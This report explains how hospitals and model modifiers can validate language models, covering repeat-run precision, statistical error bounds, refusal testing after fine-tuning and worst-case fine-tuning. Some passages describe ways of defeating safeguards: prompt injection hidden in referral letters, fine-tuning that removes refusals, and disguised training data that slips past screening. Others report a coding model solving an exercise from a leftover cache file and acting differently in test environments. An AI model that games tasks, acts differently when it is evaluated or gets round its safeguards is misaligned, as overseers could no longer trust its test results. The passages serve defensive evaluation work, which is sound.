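A deployer should check a model's precision, meaning how consistent its answers are when it is given the same input repeatedly. A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so it can summarise the same medical chart differently each time. *Generative AI and large language models in medicine*, an editorial from September 2026, discusses a review by Konzmann and colleagues of models that advise tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a patient's cancer treatment. The review found that consistency between repeated answers varied substantially,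 and that many studies did not report the settings they had used. The editorial also describes work by Oami and colleagues in which consistency could fall as the task became more complex.

Repeating runs also exposes errors that a single run would probably miss. If a model leaves a drug allergy out of a particular patient's summary one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem and five runs have a 67% chance. A hospital testing a summariser should use many charts and run each a few times, rather than measure two samples 25 times each as a laboratory does, because charts differ from one another far more than serum samples do.

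Epic's second sepsis model shows why a model's usable range can depend on the site. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores during the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. At the four health systems, between 9.8% and 30.1% of the visits with sepsis met the definition of sepsis within that hour and before a blood count was available. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts can therefore use fewer of the model's scores.

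To find where a summariser gets worse, the hospital can test it on its longest and shortest charts, charts with scanned pages and charts from each specialty. To test languages, it can translate the same charts so that only the language differs. A laboratory that has verified its glucose assay from 15 to 580 reports only results in that range. Likewise, a hospital that has checked its summariser only on English charts of up to 200 pages can send all other charts to a person.

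A hospital should check a model on its own cases, because studies from other hospitals are a poor guide to which errors to expect. In San Diego, physicians complained mostly about missing information, and the Dutch study also found the model's summaries less complete than the physicians'. But the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management* reports that Small and colleagues (2025) found text from a model built into an American hospital's records to be more complete and need fewer edits, but to be more prone to invented statements. A hospital that checked only for omissions could miss these.

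Someone has to compare the model's output with the patient's chart, because staff opinions aren't enough. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (2026) describes a two-month pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise in a hospital's internal medicine division, which the researchers evaluated through anonymous surveys. Surveys can show whether physicians find a tool helpful, but physicians can't report an omission that nobody noticed.

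A hospital can test a model without risk to patients by running it in the background for a few weeks and hiding its output from the staff who provide care. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) recommends such silent testing for laboratory AI, partly because it reveals false alerts and extra work as well as errors. Staff may ignore even an accurate tool if it creates extra work. Albert (2025) reports that physicians at Emory largely ignored a model that detects bleeding in the brain, because it kept flagging patients who had just had surgery and were expected to have some bleeding.

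After these checks, a deployer can reuse the cases as routine controls. Albert reports that pathologists at the University of Pittsburgh run a daily control on one AI tool that measures tissue stains, and monitor that tool and others monthly. For some of these tools, they have standard sets of cases with known answers, which they aim to run at least every six months. A deployer of a general-purpose model could rerun such a set on a schedule and whenever the supplier announces an update.

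### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the hospital checks 300 summaries and finds no serious errors. The true error rate may not be zero, because a rare error could simply have failed to turn up. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

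For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no errors, the hospital can rule out an error rate above about 1%. The table applies this limit to a hospital that produces 100 summaries a day, on the assumption that a physician needs five minutes to check each one.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a year that the result can't rule out | Physician time |
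|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3,650 | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 1,095 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 365 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 37 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 | 2,500 hours |

Checking 300 summaries may be enough for minor errors, but one error a day is far too many if it could kill someone. A physician would need more than a year of full-time checking to rule out a rate above four such errors a year. If such an error occurs once in 10,000 summaries, checking 300 has only a 3% chance of finding it.

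Finding one error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The San Diego physicians commented on 147 summaries and reported one serious error, so if they overlooked no others, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3.2%, or about one summary in 31. It could also be much lower.

Only trials in which the error could have happened count towards n. The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston tested a purchased AI tool for prostate cancer on 318 slides before using it, and the tool missed no cancers. Only 104 of the slides contained cancer, so the upper bound on the rate of missed cancers is 3/104, or 2.9%, rather than 3/318, or 0.9%. The hospital chose its slides well, including small cancers, unusual forms and harmless tissue that resembles cancer. Its pathologists also still look at every slide themselves, which matters more for safety than a slightly tighter bound would.

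The trials must also be independent. If the hospital produces 300 summaries by running 60 charts five times each, and errors depend mostly on the chart, the bound is closer to 3/60, or 5%, than to 3/300, or 1%.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only 70% of serious errors, finding none in 300 summaries rules out serious error rates above about 1.4%. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) describes reliable reference answers as a bottleneck for hospitals that check AI tools, and suggests using expert panels, pathology results or later scans to establish the right answer. A summary can't be checked against a laboratory value, so two physicians may need to read the same chart and agree on what the summary should have said.

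A hospital can learn more about severe errors by testing the model on charts where they are likely. Suppose one chart in 200 describes a severely narrowed heart valve, the condition that the San Diego tool understated. A random sample of 300 charts would include one or two. If the hospital instead picks 100 such charts from its archive and the model summarises them all correctly, the error rate for these patients is probably below 3%. Across all charts, this error would then affect at most 3% of one in 200, or about one chart in 6,700. Establishing the same limit with random charts would take 20,000.

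This works only for errors somebody has thought of. For the rest, the hospital has to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as software that compares the allergies in the record with those in the summary, or a rule that physicians confirm important facts in the chart.

### How many hospitals test the AI they use

In 2024, 82% of US hospitals that used predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias, according to national survey figures published by ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models (71% for accuracy and 57% for bias), but these shares were up from 63% and 44% in 2023. Another 15% did not know whether their hospital evaluated accuracy. The survey was meant to be answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, so many of these hospitals probably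 had no systematic check.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey to count how many of three checks each hospital did on most of its predictive models: testing accuracy on its own data, testing for bias, and monitoring after deployment. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 47% did all three and 33% did none.

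Hospitals with fewer resources tend to test less. ASTP found that medium-sized and large hospitals, urban hospitals and those in a larger system were more likely to test locally. Healthcare Dive reports a similar pattern in the 2023 survey, where hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were also more likely to test.

These figures may make the hospitals' evaluation look better than it was. Only about half of those invited to take part in 2024 responded, although the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. The hospitals also reported on their own work, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a silent trial on thousands of patients to a quick check of a few charts.

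The evaluation questions concerned predictive AI, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. The share using it rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About a third of all hospitals used it to write discharge summaries for patients, and 26% used it to summarise charts when patients moved to another place of care. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% used at least some from companies other than their records software supplier.

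Among hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models in 2024, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did none, 28% already used it. Based on combined figures from Everson and colleagues, about 9% of hospitals with predictive AI were running a language model in their records system without having done any of the three checks on most of their older, simpler models. It seems unlikely that many of them tested the language model more thoroughly.

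### Proposals to oversee medical AI as laboratories are overseen

In December 2024, two groups published proposals, within about a week of each other, to extend the CLIA approach to medical AI. One group, led by researchers at the University of Utah, Duke University and the University of Texas, compared CLIA's quality requirements with the needs of clinical AI and suggested changes to make them fit. It meant the result to complement central schemes, not replace them. The other proposal came from Herman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, where Herman directs a hospital laboratory.

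Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, explains the reasons for the second proposal. The FDA reviews products, but an AI tool's results also depend on local patients and on how each hospital records its data. "We need to focus on the bedside," Herman said, and the FDA does not oversee that. Under CLIA, each tool would also need a named person responsible for it, a check at every hospital that uses it, written procedures and outside review. Low-risk tools would face lighter requirements, as low-risk laboratory tests do. Herman also wants the companies that host clinical AI to share the responsibility.

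Naming a responsible person may be the most useful part. ASTP found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one body accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. ASTP compares this favourably with banks, which have several layers of control. But *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), based on interviews with people who work on hospital AI, describes monitoring as poorly developed and responsibility for it as unclear. When four committees are accountable, each can assume that another has checked the summaries, but a single named person, such as a laboratory director, can't.

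An earlier paper, Panch, Duralde and colleagues' *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* (2022), also proposed combining local and central oversight, with local oversight as the default and central regulators concentrating on the riskiest uses. According to TechTarget's *Researchers Call for ‘Distributed Approach’ to Clinical AI Regulation*, these involve tools that act without a clinician's review, could seriously harm patients, or are for national use, such as in screening programmes. Panch and colleagues accepted that hospitals were not ready and would first need trained staff and clear rules on who is liable.

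The eleven recommendations in ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, from July 2026, are more detailed. ADLM wants hospitals to verify and validate AI, whether bought or built in-house, on patients like their own before using it. It also wants outside bodies to run the equivalent of proficiency testing, and payers to cover the cost of oversight as well as the AI. ADLM represents laboratory professionals, who would gain work and influence if hospitals took this advice, but who also have decades of practice at this kind of checking.

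Pathologists already hold AI to a stricter standard than the short check. Albert, writing in the College of American Pathologists' magazine, says that laboratories must fully validate an AI tool even if the FDA has authorised it. A general-purpose model, which no regulator has cleared for summarising charts, should need at least as much validation.

### Cost and small hospitals

Cost is the main objection to these proposals. Penn LDI expects health records companies and others to argue that CLIA-style rules would be too burdensome and stifle innovation. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled who would pay. The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* warns that badly designed regulation could delay life-saving products or add needless expense. It favours inexpensive, periodic checks after deployment for devices whose unpredictable output could seriously harm patients.

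The burden would be heaviest for small hospitals. Checking 300 summaries takes about 25 hours of a physician's time whether the hospital has 25 beds or 1,000. A small hospital may have no one with the skills to design the check, and it might decide not to use AI at all. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* warns that this difference in technology can lead to a gap in care for rural and independent hospitals.

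Exempting small hospitals would be a poor solution, though, because the developer's evidence may fit their patients worst. Penn LDI cites a 2020 finding that most of the data used to train medical AI came from California, New York or Massachusetts, and that many other states contributed none. Rural hospitals therefore have more reason than most to doubt that a supplier's figures apply to their patients.

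Sharing the work is a more promising reply. If ten small hospitals use the same summariser and each checks 30 charts, finding no errors in the 300 charts rules out an average error rate above about 1%. Each hospital needs only two and a half hours of a physician's time. Pooling is good at finding faults in the product, but weaker at finding faults in one hospital's use of it. If one of the ten has an unusual records system and an error rate of 10%, its own 30 charts still have a 4% chance of showing no errors. With an error rate of 5%, that chance rises to about 21%.

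A supplier could reduce the work further by providing charts with agreed summaries. A regulator could exempt tools that only help with scheduling, much as CLIA waives the short check for simple tests. With these allowances, cost is a good reason to keep the check small, but not to drop it for a tool that lists a patient's medicines for physicians.

### Whether to repeat the dangerous-capability tests

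A deployer can reasonably skip the developer's tests for weapons and cyberattacks, just as a laboratory that verifies a cleared glucose assay does not repeat all of the maker's studies. The sepsis figures varied between hospitals because their patients differed, but a model's knowledge of chemistry is in its weights, so it is the same at every site. One good test by a skilled team can therefore serve every customer, and hospitals that repeated it would learn very little more.

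A hospital would also do the test badly. It would be testing the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, so a low score might show only that the refusals work. The hospital has no weapons experts, its contract may forbid the questions, and any dangerous instructions the model produced would be left on the hospital's computers.

No regulator has reviewed the developer's results, which is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to repeat the weapons tests. A laboratory would have to run a full study of an assay that no regulator had reviewed. But an outside evaluator with access to a version of the model that does not refuse is much better placed than a hospital to repeat the tests. The hospital can ask whether an evaluator has tested the model it is buying, and how much access the evaluator had.

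The hospital should check whether the safeguards work on its own connection. In Anthropic's September tests, adding the claude.ai system prompt cut failures on harmful requests from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 210. Suppose a developer supplied 50 such requests, with similar failure rates. The hospital would see at least one failure about 94% of the time if a safeguard this effective were missing, and about 21% of the time if it were in place. A single failure would therefore be a reason to run more requests before calling the supplier.

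The hospital should also test for harm that only its own systems make possible. A summariser might reveal one patient's record to someone asking about another, or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a referral letter. The developer has neither the records nor the letters. The hospital could plant a harmless instruction in 300 test letters, such as a request to add a particular word to the summary, and count how often the model follows it. If the model never does, the rate for instructions of that kind is probably below 1%, but an attacker who can keep rewording the instruction may still find a version that works.

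## What testing a modified model requires, and who can do it

The hospital that fine-tunes its model can no longer use the developer's refusal rates, because they were measured on the original model. It has to measure its own, much as the laboratory did when it moved its glucose assay from serum to urine. The hospital has an advantage over the laboratory because it can usually still run the original. Putting the same questions to both versions shows what the fine-tuning changed.

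### Validating a fine-tuned model

Suppose the hospital has trained an open-weight model on several thousand of its own discharge notes. Before it looks at any test results, it should write down which results would stop it from using the new model. Otherwise, after weeks of work, staff may talk themselves into accepting a bad result.

It makes sense to test how well the modified model writes notes first, because a model that writes poor notes needs no safety tests. Physicians can score notes from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which model wrote them. They should also score notes that the original model writes when its instructions include a few worked examples. In the Aarau study, fine-tuning beat that simpler method by one point on a scale from 9 to 45. A hospital that finds a gain this small can use the original model without fine-tuning and skip most of the other tests.

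The hospital has to test the model's safety separately from the quality of its notes. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well safety survives harmless fine-tuning, found that output quality often held steady or improved while harmful behaviour returned. To test safety, the hospital has to give both versions the same harmful requests, with the system prompt and settings that its staff will use. These settings include temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In the Llama models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, a higher temperature always raised the average share of unsafe requests that the models fulfilled. When the researchers ran the same test five times on a single model, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, so one run may not be enough.

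The hospital should mix in harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a physician's question about overdoses. Otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Someone has to read a sample of the answers, because automated scorers can label meaningless replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained to answer with one letter or word often answered unsafe requests the same way, and Llama Guard, an automated scorer from Meta, labelled many of these replies unsafe. A model trained on discharge notes might similarly answer a question about explosives with a garbled discharge note, which is a different fault from giving dangerous information about explosives.

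The choice of scorer can also change the conclusion. One scorer in that study counted any answer that fulfilled the request, while the other, Llama Guard, looked for harmful content. By Llama Guard's count, only the smallest model was more harmful on average at the end of training than before, and one was safer. Fraser and colleagues had found a substantial increase in harmfulness in every case, but they used the first scorer and mostly different models and data. A hospital should use two scorers and at least two sets of requests, and look closely wherever the results disagree.

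The test also has to ask for dangerous or dishonest help on subjects unrelated to the training. Because Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misbehaviour, it should make each request twice, once in ordinary wording and once laid out like a discharge note. It needs far more than the usual eight questions.

Finally, the hospital has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, because even a different random seed can change the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the training method or the model's tools, which is sensible advice for modifiers too.

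### How many prompts it takes

Say the original model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the requests, and the hospital wants to know if fine-tuning has raised this to 3%. It is looking only for a rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real rise of this size. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of prompts for each version is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

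The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The failure rates before and after are p₁ and p₂. With 1% and 3%:

n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 600

The 440 requests that Fraser and colleagues used would detect this tripling about two-thirds of the time, and the 1,840 in the later study would detect it almost always. Larger changes take far fewer prompts to detect, and about 15 are enough if fine-tuning raises the failure rate from 5% to 40%. Rare failures take many more, with about 6,200 prompts needed to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%.

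This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both versions get the same prompts, the hospital can instead compare the answers prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both versions fail, or both behave well, reveal nothing about the change. Only the disagreements count. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the new version fails, and c the share on which only the original fails:

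n = [1.645 × √(b + c) + 0.842 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² ÷ (b − c)²

The difference b − c is still 2 points, so the saving depends on how often the two versions fail on the same prompts.

| Share of the original's failures that the new version repeats | b | c | Prompts, each given to both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0% | 0% | 310 |
| Half | 2.5% | 0.5% | 460 |
| Only as many as chance would produce | 2.97% | 0.97% | 610 |

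In the best case, pairing halves the number of prompts needed. The formula slightly underestimates that number when there are so few disagreements. If the versions were equally safe, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that five disagreements all went against the new one, which is low enough for a 5% test. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least five, the hospital needs about 335 prompts. It can't know the overlap in advance, so it should plan for 600, and any overlap will make the result more precise.

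Scoring errors can increase the number of prompts needed by more than pairing reduces it. If an automated scorer wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, the measured rates become about 6% and 8%, and the hospital needs roughly 2,200 prompts to tell them apart. It is far cheaper to stay at 600 prompts and have someone read the roughly 80 answers flagged across both versions.

The usual rule is to release the model unless the test finds a statistically significant rise in failures. If failures have tripled, a hospital following this rule will still release the model 20% of the time, and more often if it tests with fewer prompts, so the rule rewards careless testing. The hospital would do better to require evidence that the rise is under 2 percentage points, by checking that the upper confidence limit on the difference is below that figure. With 600 prompts per version, a model whose failure rate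 had not changed would pass about 97% of the time, and one whose failures had tripled would pass about 5% of the time.

If the hospital wants the same assurance for requests laid out like discharge notes, it needs another 600. That makes 2,400 answers, compared with the 50 requests that were enough to check the safeguards on an unmodified model. Most of this is computer time. As an indication of the cost, the 2025 paper *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* estimates that running GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, cost $81 on GPT-4.5 and about $1 on DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices.

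### What two commercial modifiers published

Companies with far more expertise than a hospital also modify open-weight models. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, further trained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party censors, and released the result as R1 1776. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

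Composer 2 is an unusually large modification. Cursor confirmed that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi only after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president then said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base model. If that is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or about nine times the EU's threshold for treating a modifier as a provider.

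The table compares what Perplexity reported in *R1 1776* and on the model's Hugging Face page with what Cursor reported in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Type of test | R1 1776 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | More than 1,000 prompts on censored subjects, in several languages | Tasks from Cursor's own engineers, plus two public coding tests |
| Comparison with the original | Similar scores in maths and reasoning | 61.3, up from 36.0, on Cursor's own test |
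| Behaviour towards users | Evasive or sanitised answers | Ambiguous requests, following instructions, unwanted edits, interruptions |
| Refusal of harmful requests | None published | None published |
| Dangerous capabilities | None published | None published |

Perplexity seriously tested the model for its new purpose, using human annotators and AI judges to score the answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* also names four public tests used to compare the model's general abilities with the original's. But Perplexity was training the model to stop declining one kind of question, and an obvious risk is that it also stops declining others. Testing it on 600 harmful requests before and after training would have been a smaller test than the one Perplexity published. The training may have weakened the model's refusals only slightly if DeepSeek-R1 was already easy to persuade to answer harmful requests,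 but the published results don't show whether this was the case.

For Composer 2, the more important gap concerns capability. Cursor's training greatly improved the model's coding, and coding skill is useful for finding and exploiting security flaws. The score on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, rose from 47.3 to 61.7. Any cyberattack tests that Moonshot had run on Kimi K2.5 would therefore be poor evidence about Composer 2. Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, would have been a cheap place to start. The repository paper reports that running it cost $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1 and $197 on GPT-4.5.

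Cursor tested the model with a fixed copy of the software that customers use, which avoids the common mistake of testing one configuration and selling another. It has also been open about bad behaviour during training. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of the next model on the same base, describes how that model solved an exercise by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file. Cursor's monitoring tools caught this, but the announcement gives no rate for such behaviour and no safety test results.

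That behaviour could also distort tests. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital, Composer 2's research lead agrees that the model behaves differently when it recognises a fake environment. A modifier's tests in artificial environments could then make the model look safer, or less safe, than it is in real use.

Both companies may have run safety tests that they didn't publish, and Cursor could block harmful requests elsewhere in its product, but a customer can't rely on either. The companies published the tests that help sell their products, and they had ample resources to run the missing refusal tests.

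### What modifiers lack for dangerous-capability tests

Most organisations that modify a model don't need to repeat the developer's weapons-related tests, because the data they add, such as hospital discharge notes, contains little dangerous knowledge. Training a model on virology papers or exploit code does add such knowledge, so someone has to measure how it changes what the model can do.

An organisation that deploys a modified model will usually lack the specialists needed to test it. When OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous fine-tuning could make a model, it used training data it had created with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Wallace and colleagues remark that a novice probably couldn't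 assemble some of this material.

Much of the test material is also restricted, so the modifier may have to make do with public questions.

Some testers also lack the access they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that finding the upper limit of a system's risk requires a version without safeguards. A customer of a closed model can't get one. A modifier with open weights could make one by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, as Wallace and colleagues did, bringing refusals close to 0%. But the modifier would then have a model on its own computers that would comply with unsafe requests from anyone who stole it.

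The cost would be out of proportion to most modifications. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest kind of outside audit, which lasts several weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for the next level. These audits cover frontier developers, so a narrower test of one modified model should cost less. But the hospital's fine-tuning in the earlier example took 24 hours on one processor. If that processor rents for $3 an hour, the cheapest audit would cost about 4,000 times as much as the training.

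Even specialists can't confirm that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave.

### Worst-case tests and buffers

The developer can modify the model itself before release. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version to make it as dangerous as they could. They removed its refusals, trained it on biology with access to a web browser, and trained it separately on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing.

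The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal biology test but one, where it was a point better. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. That last comparison makes DeepSeek-R1 look safer than it is, because nobody had fine-tuned it to be dangerous.

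A test like this lets a developer leave a buffer for the changes that others will probably make. Suppose the developer treats 60% on a virology test as its limit, and the model scores 40% as released and 52% after the developer has tried its best to make it more dangerous. The developer can then release the model with a buffer of 8 points for methods it didn't try. A hospital that trains the same model on discharge notes can reasonably assume that its version is still within the buffer. Williams and colleagues propose that developers leave larger buffers if they allow riskier modifications, and state when a modifier has probably exceeded them.

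Buffers work better for capabilities than for refusals, because a developer can't leave a useful margin on a safeguard that is easily undone. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making a model refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. In one case, ten unrelated training examples broke a leading method of making models forget.

They are more hopeful about removing dangerous material from the data before the main training, because a modifier can't reactivate something the model never learned. The evidence is mixed. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data strongly resisted harmful fine-tuning. However, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on its biology scores. Halving is a mild form of filtering, so both findings may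 be right. Filtering also can't stop a deployer from supplying the missing knowledge through retrieval.

In 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing and then more widely. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of good practice, though Z.AI co-wrote their framework. They also consider worst-case fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release, and want stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones.

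A developer sets a buffer once, based on the methods available at the time, and better training data, tools or scaffolds may use it up a year later. The developer of a closed model can then tighten its safeguards. But as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses, an open-weight release is irreversible, so its buffer also has to cover the methods of later years.

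### Checks on models customised through a developer's service

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the developer or its cloud partner runs the training and can check the customer, the data and the finished model. Williams and colleagues suggest vetting customers before allowing them to fine-tune, checking for training data on weapons, and withdrawing access if the training has damaged the safeguards.

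Checking the data is the least reliable of these. Fraser and colleagues mention that OpenAI screened GPT-4o's fine-tuning data for openly harmful examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and a filter for harmful text will not flag them. Determined attackers can also disguise harmful data. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers secretly trained GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions despite checks on the data and on the model's inputs and outputs.

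Testing the finished model avoids both problems, and the developer is best placed to do it because it has the private refusal tests, the specialists and the version without safeguards. The amount of work is also quite small. Microsoft says hundreds of customers use fine-tuned versions of two GPT-4o models. If there were 500 such versions, testing each with 600 prompts would take 300,000 answers, and the original model would have to answer the prompts only once.

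Google and Microsoft are well placed to run these tests in 2026, because both still let customers fine-tune closed models. A hospital should ask for results from before and after fine-tuning on its own version, rather than assume the provider has run the tests, and should ask for new results whenever it retrains the model. The provider can't judge whether the discharge notes are any good, so the hospital has to test those itself.

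These checks cover fewer of those who modify models as developers stop offering fine-tuning. When OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, some of its customers will probably switch to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any provider checking the training data or the resulting model.

### Outside evaluators and shared tests

A modifier can also hire an evaluator, and several organisations do this work in 2026. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs tested Anthropic's safeguards, and METR assesses models' autonomy and their use in AI research. Their published work is mostly for frontier developers, who can pay and grant special access.

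In the cheapest level of audit described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a small team spends a few weeks with the system and largely trusts the company's statements. The team might conclude that it found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. This kind of audit can reveal obvious failures, but it will miss capabilities that take skill to bring out. Its conclusions also go out of date quickly. A company that retrains its model every quarter would need four audits a year, or a cheaper test to show whether the last audit still applied.

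Shared test suites are the most affordable option for small modifiers. Someone writes the tests once, and every modifier runs them or sends its model to a body that does. Open collections of tests already exist and can cost very little to run. A shared suite would also let modifiers compare results, much as proficiency testing does for laboratories. If 40 hospitals fine-tuned the same model and 35 kept its refusals intact, the other five would know that they could have avoided weakening theirs.

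Models may have already learned the questions in public test suites, and a modifier can, deliberately or not, keep adjusting the model's training until the score looks good. A central body that keeps its questions private avoids both problems, but modifiers have to trust it with their models. A hospital might refuse, because a model trained on patients' records can sometimes repeat parts of them.

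### Once the weights are public

For open weights, all of these arrangements depend on the modifier's goodwill, because the developer can't see who has the model or what they have done to it. A team that wants to strip out a model's safeguards and republish it won't hire an evaluator, and Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can do this for people who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves.

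Developers also build new models from modified ones. R1 1776's page on Hugging Face lists 11 further fine-tuned models, 12 compressed versions and one merge with another model. A hospital that downloads one of the compressed versions gets DeepSeek's model after two rounds of changes, and it can't learn from the model card or DeepSeek's original results how often that version refuses harmful requests.

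A hosting service could help because it holds copies of many modified models and knows which are popular. It could run a shared test suite on the most downloaded models and display the results beside each one. Tse and colleagues suggest something similar when they recommend technical monitoring of publicly hosted versions. This would reach people who modify models carelessly, and would at least warn users about those who do so maliciously. It would miss models shared elsewhere and those kept in-house, such as a hospital's own model trained on its patients' notes.

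## Failures that neither party's tests catch

A product can still fail after the developer has tested the model well and the hospital has run all of these checks. The developer may replace the model a month later, or another supplier may change a different part of the product. Some faults are so rare that no single hospital is likely to see the same one twice. Laboratories have long dealt with products that change after the initial check, because an assay's chemicals run out and the next batch may behave differently.

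### How laboratories check a new batch

Under the CLIA regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, a laboratory must check each new batch and shipment of reagents, the chemicals used in its tests, for the expected reaction. After a complete change of reagents, it must also run its control samples before it tests patients again. CAP TODAY (2022) describes comparing the batches on patients' samples as best practice. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* suggests using at least three such samples and advises against relying on a single control measurement.

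Tests on control samples can miss errors that affect patients' results. *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a technician at a hospital laboratory in Nanjing accidentally switched to a new batch of reagent for creatinine, a waste product that indicates how well the kidneys are working. The two control samples read 135 and 449.5 micromoles per litre with the old batch, and 134.6 and 445 with the new one. But across 20 patients' samples measured with both batches, the new batch read 34% higher on average. One patient's result rose from 51.7 to 121.1.

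Staff noticed the problem because several results did not fit the patients' symptoms or earlier tests. They remeasured all 360 patients' samples with the old reagent before sending out any reports. Chen and colleagues think the controls missed the fault because they differ in composition from patients' serum. The old batch had scored 100% in a proficiency test two months earlier, but that score was no evidence about the new batch.

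The laboratory's usual procedure would probably have caught the fault if the technician had followed it. It requires staff to test samples from five patients with both batches and reject the new batch if two or more results differ by more than 12%. Ten of the 20 samples differed by more than that, so testing five of them at random would have led to rejection about 85% of the time.

A hospital that reruns a standard set of charts after every model update could be misled, as the laboratory was by its controls. If the charts are old or unusually tidy, a new version may summarise them perfectly and still do worse on current patients' charts. It is safer to run both the old and new versions on recent charts as well. The hospital can also watch daily figures, such as the median length of a summary or the number of medicines listed. In Nanjing, the median creatinine result was 102 on the day of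 the switch, whereas the daily medians for the previous month had all been between 61 and 70.

### What developers promise about versions

A deployer can compare two versions only while both are available. The table shows the minimum notice that OpenAI and Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) promised in late 2026 to give before retiring a model.

| Type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
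| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
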